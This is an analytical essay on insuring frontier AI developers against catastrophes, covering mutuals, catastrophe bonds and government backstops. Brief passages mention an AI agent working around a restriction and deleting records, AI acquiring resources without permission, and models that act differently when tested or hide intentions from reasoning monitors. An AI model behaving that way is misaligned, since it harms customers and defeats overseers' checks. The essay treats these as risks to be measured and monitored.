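An AI developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe, meaning it couldn't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the developer's owners could lose at most $50 billion, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the owners, so they won't buy it if it costs $200 million a year. A $5 billion insurance policy hardly changes their decision, since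 they would lose their $50 billion with or without it. Insurance therefore creates little moral hazard for a disaster on that scale, though it would create more for a $3 billion disaster that the policy covered in full.

The insurer also has little reason to insist on the safeguard. It has only $5 billion at stake, so the safeguard would cut its expected claims by $5 million a year. Even if it passed all of that saving on as a lower premium, the developer would gain $55 million from spending $200 million. On these invented figures, insurance with limits of a few billion dollars could not give a single developer enough reason to pay for expensive precautions against the worst disasters.

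The safeguard is easier to justify if it comes from research that every developer can use. Five developers in the same position would together gain $275 million, more than the $200 million cost, but none would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five could charge each a share. Trout compares this to American car insurers, which jointly funded crash-safety ratings that no single driver would have paid for.

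In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) responds to Schwarcz and Wolff by arguing that cyber insurers have improved. He says many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to demand certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff don't deny that insurers ask for it. They object that insurers don't know how much it helps, and both they and Trout could be right.

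Trout also argues that crude prices do some good, because a premium based on size rises as a developer does more business and so discourages reckless growth, even if it doesn't reward careful engineering. Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well. By the 1970s, American nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but regulators and operators were working on the same problem, so nobody can say how much insurers contributed.

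He sets demanding conditions for AI insurers to do as well:

- The law should make clear who is liable for a catastrophe, preferably without any need to prove fault. Otherwise a liability insurer may find lawyers a better investment than engineers.
- Developers should have to disclose their safeguards and incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models is a start.
- Insurers should require a safety standard before they sell a policy, test the models themselves and share data on incidents.
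- If the market doesn't provide the cover, governments should require developers to insure against catastrophes, though not against routine losses. They should also forbid developers to meet the requirement through captives of their own.

On the first condition, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments to a California working group that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others, since a company that owes nothing has nothing to insure. The last condition deals with the problem OPIC had at Grasberg, because a developer could not escape a demanding insurer by going without cover. The developer could still look for a more lenient one, which is partly why Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together.

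AIUC, Trout's employer, would profit if governments took this advice. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to report incidents and safeguards, and both expect insurers left to themselves to handle catastrophes poorly. The evidence from cyber insurance seems to apply better to some AI customers than to others. An insurer with 50,000 small customers can't afford to examine each one, so it will probably send the electricity company a questionnaire. An insurer with five frontier developers could spend millions examining each, though it still might not learn enough.

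### What could an underwriter check today?

An underwriter visiting a frontier developer today could find out which models the company runs and who can access their weights, read the incident logs, and check whether staff followed the company's published safety rules before the last release. At the electricity company, the underwriter could ask an engineer to use the manual override and watch what happened. OPIC's consultants made similar checks at Grasberg, where anyone could measure the sediment in a river.

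The underwriter learns less from testing the model itself, although Trout is right that a developer can test a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear operator can rehearse a meltdown. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a dangerous failure, the underwriter can be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. At one failure per 1,000 tries, an agent would fail 10,000 times in ten million tasks. The tests also cover only situations their designers thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

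Few insurers could run such tests themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may try to hire technology firms, as cyber insurers have. Insurers could also turn to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, but they would have to consider how independent it is. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, was on METR's board when he, Trout and Kvist argued for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

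Test results for one model may also not apply to the next. If a model passes mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the developer may build a far more capable successor without taking any more care. A one-year policy priced on the first model's tests could soon cover a different risk, much as OPIC's policy came to cover a mine twice the size OPIC had agreed to insure. The insurer could name the covered models in the policy and require notice, new tests and perhaps a new price before the developer released or began using a more capable one.

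The underwriter would also need to see documents the developer keeps from the public. The developer might fear that anything it showed an insurer would turn up in a lawsuit. Some lawyers avoid recording safeguards after a cyber attack for the same reason.

An insurer might also require the developer to monitor its models while they work. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use software to check this text for signs of bad intentions. But a monitor that works well on one model may miss more in the next.

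An insurer that requires monitoring therefore can't assume it will work as well on the next model, the way it can assume a sprinkler system will work about as well next year. Its testers could plant dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary work, count how many the monitor catches, and repeat the test with every new model. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted actions in one model and 70 in the next, the insurer would have a firm reason to raise the premium or demand a fix. It would still not know how well the monitor would work against a model that was trying to hide something the testers had not imagined.

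Cancelling the policy would be a poor response to such a result. When OPIC cancelled Freeport's cover, only Freeport lost protection. But if a liability insurer cancelled a developer's cover because its newest model looked dangerous, the people the model might harm would lose a source of compensation just when they were most likely to need it. American states address this problem in compulsory car insurance, often by requiring insurers to notify the authorities before dropping a driver. A similar rule for developers' insurers would let a regulator stop a release, or find other cover, before the old policy ended.

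## Could AI developers share the risk among themselves or sell it to investors?

If an insurer dropped a frontier developer, a regulator would find little other cover for it. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few specialists might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market for cover much above $500 million would probably fail. Developers could instead insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or pay investors to carry the risk through catastrophe bonds. People advocated both ideas in 2026.

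### A mutual owned by developers

Political risk insurers already share large deals by each taking a small part, and MIGA passes most of its exposure to reinsurers. The companies that share the phosphate mine's policy are all in the insurance business, whereas in a mutual the customers carry each other's risk. Trout and colleagues recalled in an opinion piece that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in 1752, when Philadelphia's closely packed wooden houses kept burning down, and that it encouraged people to build in brick.

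In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI's risks, and that most lawsuits settle without any expert finding out what went wrong. A mutual would put the developers' own money at stake, enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, so they share Trout's commercial interest in the idea.

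If a member's AI agent worked around a restriction and deleted a customer's records, engineers from the other members would study the logs, find the cause and propose a fix. The mutual could then make that fix a condition of every member's cover.

There is decent evidence that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting as good private regulators are mutuals. Members know the business, have less to gain from cheating an insurer they own, and put pressure on each other. Trout thinks government compensation funds do worst. One example is the US oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel that careful and careless companies pay alike. A developers' mutual that charged every member the same rate would have some of that weakness.

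### The nuclear precedent

The closest model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual founded in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. It writes essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to the credit rating agency AM Best. NEIL aims to hold enough money to pay two claims for the full limit. If it needed more, it could demand up to ten times its yearly premium from each member. Members must therefore keep an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. NEIL has never made such a demand.

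*Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014), which Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) issued for the South Texas Project nuclear plant, shows how large such a demand could be. The plant's operator paid a premium of $4,785,000 for the year, so NEIL could have asked for another $47,850,000.

Utilities also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Staff from other utilities join its inspection teams, and chief executives must attend the meeting where the results are discussed. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about two of its coal-fired ones. According to slides published by CSIS, INPO's pressure can lead to a plant shutting down, and its rating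 of a plant affects the insurance premium. James Ellis, then INPO's head, listed insurance rates, numerical grades and industry pressure as ways of holding members to account.

INPO took time to gain this authority, because some members challenged it in its first five years. It also keeps its reports confidential. This would suit AI developers, but the public would then have to trust the mutual's judgement, as it had to trust OPIC's at Grasberg.

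The nuclear precedent is weaker for liability, because NEIL mainly pays for damage to its members' own property. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that an operator might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, which only NEIL provides. For harm to the public, American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, provides the first layer of cover, and federal law requires the operators to share only the layer above it. According to Trout, the pool also employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges some of them more afterwards. An insurer can therefore do much of this work without being owned by its customers.

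### What five members could pay

NEIL draws on dozens of plants, whereas an AI mutual might have only five members. Suppose each member buys a $2 billion limit and pays $100 million a year, and the mutual can require each to contribute up to ten times its annual premium, or $1 billion. A claim would be hardest to cover in the first year, when the mutual has collected only $500 million in premiums. The table assumes that a developer whose model causes a catastrophe can't pay anything beyond the premiums it has already paid.

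| Members with a full claim in the first year | Mutual owes | Mutual holds | It can call from the others | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $2bn | $0.5bn | $4bn | None |
| Two | $4bn | $0.5bn | $3bn | $0.5bn |
| Three | $6bn | $0.5bn | $2bn | $3.5bn |
| All five | $10bn | $0.5bn | Nothing | $9.5bn |

The other members could afford to cover one failure. Each would pay $375 million, a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle its copyright case. But the policy limit protects them, so victims of a $500 billion catastrophe would still get only $2 billion from the mutual.

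Several failures at once would be a bigger problem. If a technique that defeats one model's safeguards also defeats two others', the mutual could pay only about 42 cents of each dollar it had promised. Even after a single failure, the mutual would need the money just as customers and lenders were losing confidence in every AI company. NEIL's rule on credit ratings and collateral would help, provided the collateral wasn't AI shares. Trout and colleagues also want the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

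### Rivals, antitrust and free riders

Nuclear utilities accepted peer review because an accident at one plant would hurt them all, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. AI developers have the same reason to cooperate, but they compete far more directly than the utilities did, since most utilities served separate regions. An engineer who reviews a rival's incident might learn what the rival's unreleased model can do. The mutual could have its own staff review the most sensitive incidents, but it would then lose some of the expertise that makes peer review attractive.

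AI developers could form a mutual insurer even though they are rivals. Many of the largest American law firms do this while competing for clients, as a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out. The post favours a law that would make developers share the damages a bankrupt rival couldn't pay. This would give them a reason to form a mutual, because they would already be liable for each other's unpaid damages.

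AI developers have also begun to work together. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Do Rosario's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that two months later OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree to limit the development of more powerful models. Neither step obliges a developer to pay a rival's damages, so they are only modest evidence that developers would join a mutual insurer.

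Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing losses and paying for safety research should be fairly easy to defend. A rule that members need the mutual's approval to release a model looks more like an agreement to hold back products. New companies might also have a complaint if the law required developers to buy cover and the only seller belonged to the five largest, because those five could keep out a sixth by refusing to insure it or charging too much. Congress could exempt the mutual and have a regulator hear appeals from companies it turned away, but it would have to decide how much control over the industry to give the members in return.

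A voluntary mutual would also attract free riders. A developer that stayed out would pay no premiums but still benefit from the mutual's research and the industry's better reputation. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear startups are now reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. AI startups could be reluctant for the same reasons.

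In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil argues that safety assessors stay honest when they lose money by being wrong. The mutual meets this condition better than an auditor paid by the developer, since every member would pay for a bad judgement. But five members who all want to release models quickly might still agree on a lenient standard.

Negligence law could make this worse, because courts often compare a company's conduct with what is normal in its industry. Trout points out that a monopoly insurer then has less interest in research that would raise the normal standard, since customers that fell short of it could become easier to sue. Strict liability would remove that reason for keeping standards low, because developers would owe damages however careful their rivals were.

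### A narrow mandate without captives

Trout does not expect a mutual to form by itself, and compares two ways in which governments could require developers to buy cover.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
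| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons |
| Who can sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete to sell small policies, wait for claims data and exclude catastrophes. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have too much at stake to wait for that data. At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if anyone sold it at that rate. Trout thinks the largest developers could afford high premiums.

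Trout expects the largest AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, to use pure captives, which insure only their owner, if the law lets them. A captive would have little reason to question its owner's plans. The parent would also still be paying for its own losses, so if a catastrophe bankrupted it, the captive would give victims only the money the parent had already set aside. Smaller developers would be worse off too, because the richest companies would have left the pool. A mutual is sometimes called a group captive, but in a mutual a member's rivals pay for its mistakes and can object to them.

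If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly. Premiums would be higher than a mutual's, because a joint scheme has to make a profit for its owners, while a mutual returns its surplus to its members. The threat gives developers a reason to cooperate. But insurers would have to come up with $2 billion or more for each developer, and the nuclear pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is still not much above its 1957 level.

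*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a more limited industry pool that would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses while the federal government reinsured the extreme ones. Such a pool would gather claims data sooner, and its members could easily afford the losses. But ordinary insurers already cover many of these losses, so developers have less need to pool their money for them.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

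A mutual can't easily survive a disaster that ruins most of its members at once. A bond could still pay, because investors hand over the money in advance. Companies already use such bonds to cover natural disasters, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did for earthquakes in 2020.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests that developers do the same for AI. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he too could profit if the idea caught on. Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond. Hedge funds and other investors buy the bond for $100 million, which the vehicle puts into safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If, during the three years, a catastrophe meets the bond's definition (the trigger), the vehicle pays out the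 money and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get their $100 million back at the end.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add a premium of four to six times that, because investors demand more for risks they can't model well. The resulting coupon is 10% to 14%. At 12% on a $100 million bond, the developer pays $12 million a year, of which $2 million covers the expected loss. Over three years without a payout, the investors collect $36 million. If the trigger is met in the second year, they will have collected at most $24 million and lost $100 million. They would break even, compared with keeping their money in safe assets, if the true chance of a payout were about 12% a year.

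Under the pricing formula, an insurer that holds capital equal to the whole limit would charge roughly the same, $2 million for claims plus $10 million for capital, so bonds are no cheaper than fully funded insurance. Such bonds make up a small share of other markets, about 0.5% of cover in cyber insurance, which Trout and colleagues attribute to the need to set aside the full amount.

Reti and Weil want developers with weaker safeguards to pay a higher coupon. The surcharge would depend on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, built from audits and tests of dangerous capabilities. On a $100 million bond, a surcharge of two percentage points would cost $2 million a year. Developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to Reti and Weil, so the surcharge would hardly change their plans. Like a political risk underwriter's pricing model, the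 index could also rank developers correctly while every coupon was far too low.

### Would the trigger match the loss?

Buyers of these bonds face basis risk, the chance that the trigger doesn't match the loss. Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger.

- **A court award.** The bond pays when a court orders the developer to pay damages. This fits the loss closely, but a three-year bond could reach its end before the trial did. The vehicle would have to keep the investors' money for years or return it before anyone knew who was liable.
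- **A measured event.** The bond pays if, for example, an AI system gains access to resources above a set threshold without permission. This is quick. But if engineers shut the system down within an hour, the bond might pay $100 million for no harm, and if a terrorist used a model's advice to make a pathogen, it might pay nothing.
- **An industry total.** The bond pays when losses from AI across the industry pass, say, $5 billion. If one developer caused $4 billion of harm and nobody else caused any, it would get nothing. If its rivals caused the $5 billion, it could be paid without having harmed anyone.

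Reti and Weil suggest using both a measured event and a court ruling. The event would move the money into escrow, and the court would then decide whether to release it. Investors could still wait years for the ruling, but victims would at least know that the money had been set aside.

All three also depend on deciding what counts as a loss from AI. A hurricane bond can base its payout on wind speed, which weather stations measure independently of any lawsuit. Readers who commented on the article asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers acted together. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a yearly exercise that could help investors judge how large a loss might be, but not whether a particular blackout counted as a loss from AI.

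Political risk has the same difficulty. Credit default swaps already let investors trade the risk that a government will miss a payment, but if a bond paid out when a government seized a mine, someone would have to decide whether a 25% royalty counted as a seizure. Insurers leave that question to arbitrators. An AI bond would probably work best if the payout depended on an event that an outside body already establishes, such as a regulator's order to withdraw a model. But that would leave out disasters that no order could stop, and a regulator might hesitate to issue an order that cost investors $100 million.

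### How long would investors stay?

Investors in a bond can't take their money back when the news gets worse, so the developer keeps its cover until the bond matures, whereas some war-risks insurers withdrew cover within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But investors can refuse to buy the next bond. A developer could issue a third of its bonds each year so that, if they did, its cover would shrink over three years instead of ending all at once.

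The nearest precedent for a sudden retreat is terrorism insurance after September 2001. Insurers added exclusions and raised prices so sharply that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover, according to Trout. Major building projects stopped because banks had made insurance a condition of their loans, and airlines grounded planes, as Trout and colleagues recount. Bond investors might return sooner than the insurers did if they thought the new coupons overpaid them for the risk. They might also stay away longer because, unlike insurers, they have no customers to keep.

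AI bonds would probably also diversify a portfolio less than hurricane bonds do. Funds like to hold hurricane bonds alongside shares because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares at about the same time as bondholders lost money. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so a pension fund that owns an index of American shares is already heavily exposed to AI. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That bet would lose money for as long as AI shares kept rising, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate.

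Reti and Weil think that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors couldn't understand what they were buying. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could price the bonds correctly without audits and underwriting, because developers know much more about the risk than investors do.

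The first bonds would not be large. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year in coupons, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could raise that to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, each developer would have $1 billion of cover from bonds. A $2 billion policy from a mutual would bring that to $3 billion, or 15% of the cost of the $20 billion regional blackout.

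## When should a government stand behind private insurers, and on what terms?

Even if developers built a mutual and sold bonds, most of the cost of the $20 billion blackout would still be uncovered. Governments have promised to cover the top part of comparable losses from wars, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, an arrangement insurers call a backstop. The American schemes differ in who pays first and last, what the government gets in return, and what private insurers did afterwards.

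### War cover in Ukraine

DFC applicants must generally seek private cover first and show that it is inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026), a briefing for Congress. That was easy to show in Ukraine, because most private insurers had left after 2014. Under the Biden administration, DFC insured a gas pipeline, farming and manufacturing projects, healthcare and higher education in Ukraine against war damage, and backed a reinsurance programme inside the country.

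These deals made up a small share of DFC's portfolio. The Center for Global Development, which approves of DFC acting as insurer of last resort, found it unclear whether they had drawn in any private reinsurers. At a meeting in June 2026, DFC and MIGA agreed on a framework for insuring investments alongside a US-Ukrainian reconstruction fund, according to Claims Journal's *US DFC And World Bank's MIGA Setting Up Political Risk Insurance* (2026). The two agencies gave no amounts, and Ukraine's economy minister said at the meeting that the country needed a big facility to make investment less risky.

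DFC had $6.4 billion available for insurance claims in its 2025 financial year and can borrow from the Treasury if that runs out, so American taxpayers are the last to pay. In return, the government gets premiums and a way to support an ally. It is unlikely to recover much from Russia, but it can afford the losses at this scale.

### The Strait of Hormuz

DFC's next war-risk scheme was far larger. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by attacking and threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries more than a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 1 March the Norwegian insurer Gard and other large marine insurers told clients they would cancel war cover in the region, according to Al-Monitor's *Nine months into Iran war* (2026). Two days later President Trump ordered DFC to insure all maritime trade through the Gulf "at a very reasonable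 price".

On 6 March DFC offered $20 billion of reinsurance, almost ten times its largest active commitment. The Congressional Research Service put the agency's entire political risk insurance portfolio at about $1 billion.

Energy analysts at J.P. Morgan thought $20 billion was far too little. They counted about 329 vessels in the Gulf and estimated that insuring them all for oil pollution, salvage, hull damage and liability would take up to $352 billion. That estimate, which senior officials attacked, works out at about $1.07 billion a ship, so $20 billion would have paid for the total loss of about 18 ships at once. Claims on that scale were unlikely, but a shipowner wants a policy for the full amount before sailing.

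DFC named the American insurer Chubb as lead underwriter on 11 March. Chubb would set prices and terms, issue the policies and handle claims, Insurance Journal reported. At first, the policies covered only hulls, machinery and cargo. The rating agency Moody's warned that most owners of ships carrying crude oil would reject cover that left out liability, because one mine could cause an enormous spill. Chubb added liability cover on 20 March. In early April six more American insurers joined, including AIG, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. The private partners now matched DFC's money, bringing the total to $40 billion (MarineLink's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026)).

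Nobody used the facility. *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled* (Schuler, 2026) reports the explanation that Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, gave on 22 April. Shipowners had to buy the insurance to join a convoy run by the US military, he said, and there had been no convoys. The military escorted two ships in early May, but no regular convoys followed. By November the military was helping more than 30 vessels a day through the strait, yet DFC told Al-Monitor that the facility had still not been used.

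Meanwhile private insurers had kept offering cover at much higher prices. War-risk insurers usually charge little in peacetime and keep the right to cancel, so they can set a new price when fighting starts. *Washington misread Hormuz* (Sellers) cites a Lloyd's Market Association survey in which 88% of war insurers at Lloyd's were still willing to cover hulls and more than 90% were still offering cargo cover. A Marsh broker told Lin (2026, *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain*) that the extra premium had risen from 0.25% of a ship's value before the war to between 4.5% and 6%. For a $100 million tanker, that is an increase from $250,000 to about $5 million.

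CSIS puts more of the blame for the collapse in traffic on insurance, noting that liability insurers removed war cover for the strait on 5 March. The lack of cover probably did stop some ships, but traffic stayed low long after cover returned. Daily crossings fell from 135 in February to fewer than ten in early March, and had recovered only to 35 by 22 June, four days after a preliminary peace agreement. Owners were afraid of mines and missiles, and insurance doesn't protect a crew from either. In June, Chubb itself joined several Lloyd's syndicates to sell up to $200 million of hull and liability cover and $200 million of cargo cover, separately from the DFC facility.

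The hurry also gave DFC legal problems. It can commit no more than $20.5 billion to high-income countries, and the facility could have used almost all of that because most of the countries whose oil passes through the strait are high-income. DFC must also supplement private cover, which was already returning, and keep costs to taxpayers low, which is hard to do while promising a very reasonable price. Its workforce had shrunk by a quarter in 2025. The president turned to an agency built for development projects because the government had nothing better ready.

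### Terrorism: the government shares the loss

Congress created the terrorism insurance programme 14 months after the attacks of September 2001. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, the trigger in current law.

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums last year on the kinds of insurance the programme covers, and then faces $700 million in claims from a certified attack. Its deductible is 20% of those premiums, so it pays the first $200 million alone. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million, bringing its total to $300 million.

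If the whole industry's losses fall below a threshold, roughly the sum of all insurers' deductibles, the Treasury must then collect 140% of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. It would collect $560 million for the $400 million it paid. Customers of insurers that lost nothing would pay the surcharge too. For most attacks, the programme therefore works as a loan to the industry, though the Treasury may choose not to recover the money after very large ones.

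The government's promise also doesn't cover insured losses above $100 billion in a year. Insurers that have met their deductibles don't owe anything above that amount either, and policyholders would depend on Congress for the rest. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with total losses above $240 billion.

No attack has ever triggered the federal terrorism insurance programme (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Private terrorism cover almost disappeared after September 2001 but has since returned. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 Congressional Research Service study and a 2024 Treasury report, both of which credit the programme with strengthening the private market. Insurers might have returned anyway as their fear faded, though probably not as fast or to the same buildings.

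Trout and colleagues, however, regard the programme as a subsidy in practice, according to CSIS, and cite evidence that it has made the insured less careful. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's backing, whereas in Britain they pay premiums into a shared fund backed by the Treasury. The British scheme, Pool Re, was set up in 1993 after an IRA bombing campaign had driven reinsurers away, and it has so far paid every claim without the Treasury's help.

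By early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the American terrorism insurance programme beyond 2027. The House passed an extension in June by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own version, which runs to 2034, without opposition on 28 September. Both extensions would last seven years but set different thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Newsroom America reported that the House planned to vote on a terrorism insurance bill in the week of 7 December.

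### Nuclear power: nobody owes the excess

The nuclear scheme goes back to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor makers wouldn't build without protection from ruinous lawsuits, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Congress added $500 million of federal money and capped liability at the total. In 1975 it began to replace the federal layer with payments from the operators, and by 1982 the government no longer owed anything for an accident at a large commercial reactor.

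Today each large plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, whoever caused it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission currently caps contributions at about $158 million per reactor, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $15 billion. Older accounts give about $13 billion because the commission adjusts the cap for inflation every five years.

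If an accident caused $20 billion of harm to the public, private insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the operators would pay about $15 billion over more than six years. The law caps liability at the sum of those two amounts, so nobody would legally owe the remaining $4.5 billion or so. Congress promises only to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully. It could vote federal money, charge the industry more, or fail to agree.

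CSIS wrongly describes the federal government as standing behind both layers. The government did so in the early years, and it still indemnifies the Energy Department's contractors. But a bill that copied the current rules for commercial reactors would not oblige the government to pay anything for an AI catastrophe.

No accident has drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island. The private layer has grown from $60 million to $500 million, but consumer prices have risen faster, so it is worth less than it was in 1957.

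| Scheme | Pays first | Pays last | What the government gets | Private cover afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFC in Ukraine | DFC, above any retention | Taxpayers | Premiums and support for an ally | Still scarce |
| Hormuz facility | Private insurers and DFC, half each | Taxpayers, for DFC's half | A say in which ships qualify | Returned without the facility |
| Terrorism programme | Each insurer, up to its deductible | The Treasury, up to $100bn of insured losses | A duty to offer cover, yearly data and later surcharges | Returned |
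| Price-Anderson | Private insurers, up to $500m | All operators, up to about $15bn | A fund that costs taxpayers nothing | Grew more slowly than prices |

In the last two schemes, the industry has to lose a lot of its own money before taxpayers lose any.

### The proposals for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes now but phase it in. It takes the layers from Trout and colleagues, who suggest that private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and that the industry fund a pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS would put federal money above both. Elsewhere in the paper, it asks for a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the nuclear model because that keeps more of companies' own money at risk.

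If the pool held $20 billion, the regional blackout would cost insurers $0.5 billion, the industry $19.5 billion, and taxpayers nothing. In a $100 billion catastrophe, the government would pay $79.5 billion.

The industry layer would be the hardest to build. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would owe up to $4 billion each, not much more than the largest nuclear operator, with about twenty reactors, could owe today. But if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $5 billion each when investors might be abandoning all of them. The government could lend the pool money at once, so that victims wouldn't have to wait for the developers to pay, and collect it from the developers over ten years, much as it would after a terrorist attack. The government would lose money only if the developers failed before repaying the loan.

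CSIS also wants the law to define the trigger in advance by specifying a category of model failure, a threshold for total losses and a named official who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the lawsuit over Merck's NotPetya losses, which was settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A definition based on model failure would exclude losses caused by a criminal using a model that worked as its developer intended. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover those losses too.

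The stages depend on information, so CSIS would first build an incident database and ask state regulators to map which AI losses businesses can't insure. Congress needs that map to decide how large a backstop to create. Gathering this information first makes sense for the lower layers, where losses should be common enough to count. It works less well for the federal layer. Congress could wait ten years and still lack good evidence about the chance of a $100 billion incident, because even a complete record of small ones would provide little.

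### The case for acting early

With an early backstop, insurers would know the most they could lose. According to CSIS, private insurers agreed to cover terrorism, nuclear and pandemic risks only after a government had agreed to absorb the worst losses. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover from everyone else. A backstop already in force would give insurers a reason to keep offering cover.

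Hormuz is another argument for preparing in advance. DFC announced a scheme within six days of the first strikes, but the scheme didn't cover liability, ran into legal limits and relied on convoys that the military hadn't organised. Officials who had to design an AI backstop in the week after a catastrophe would probably make similar mistakes.

Governments may also be able to bargain over safety before a catastrophe. They could require a developer that wants federal protection to carry a minimum amount of private insurance, report incidents and let independent experts test its models. Congress had this power in 1957 because the reactor makers wouldn't go ahead without its help. It has less over AI developers, who are already building and selling their models with little insurance. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025.

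That growth also weakens CSIS's claim that, for most American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The claim may become truer as insurers add exclusions, and about 60% of business leaders admit they deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. But a bank that worries about a chatbot's mistakes needs a $10 million policy, and a federal promise to pay losses above $20 billion doesn't provide one. As at Hormuz, the government could build a large scheme that doesn't address the actual problem.

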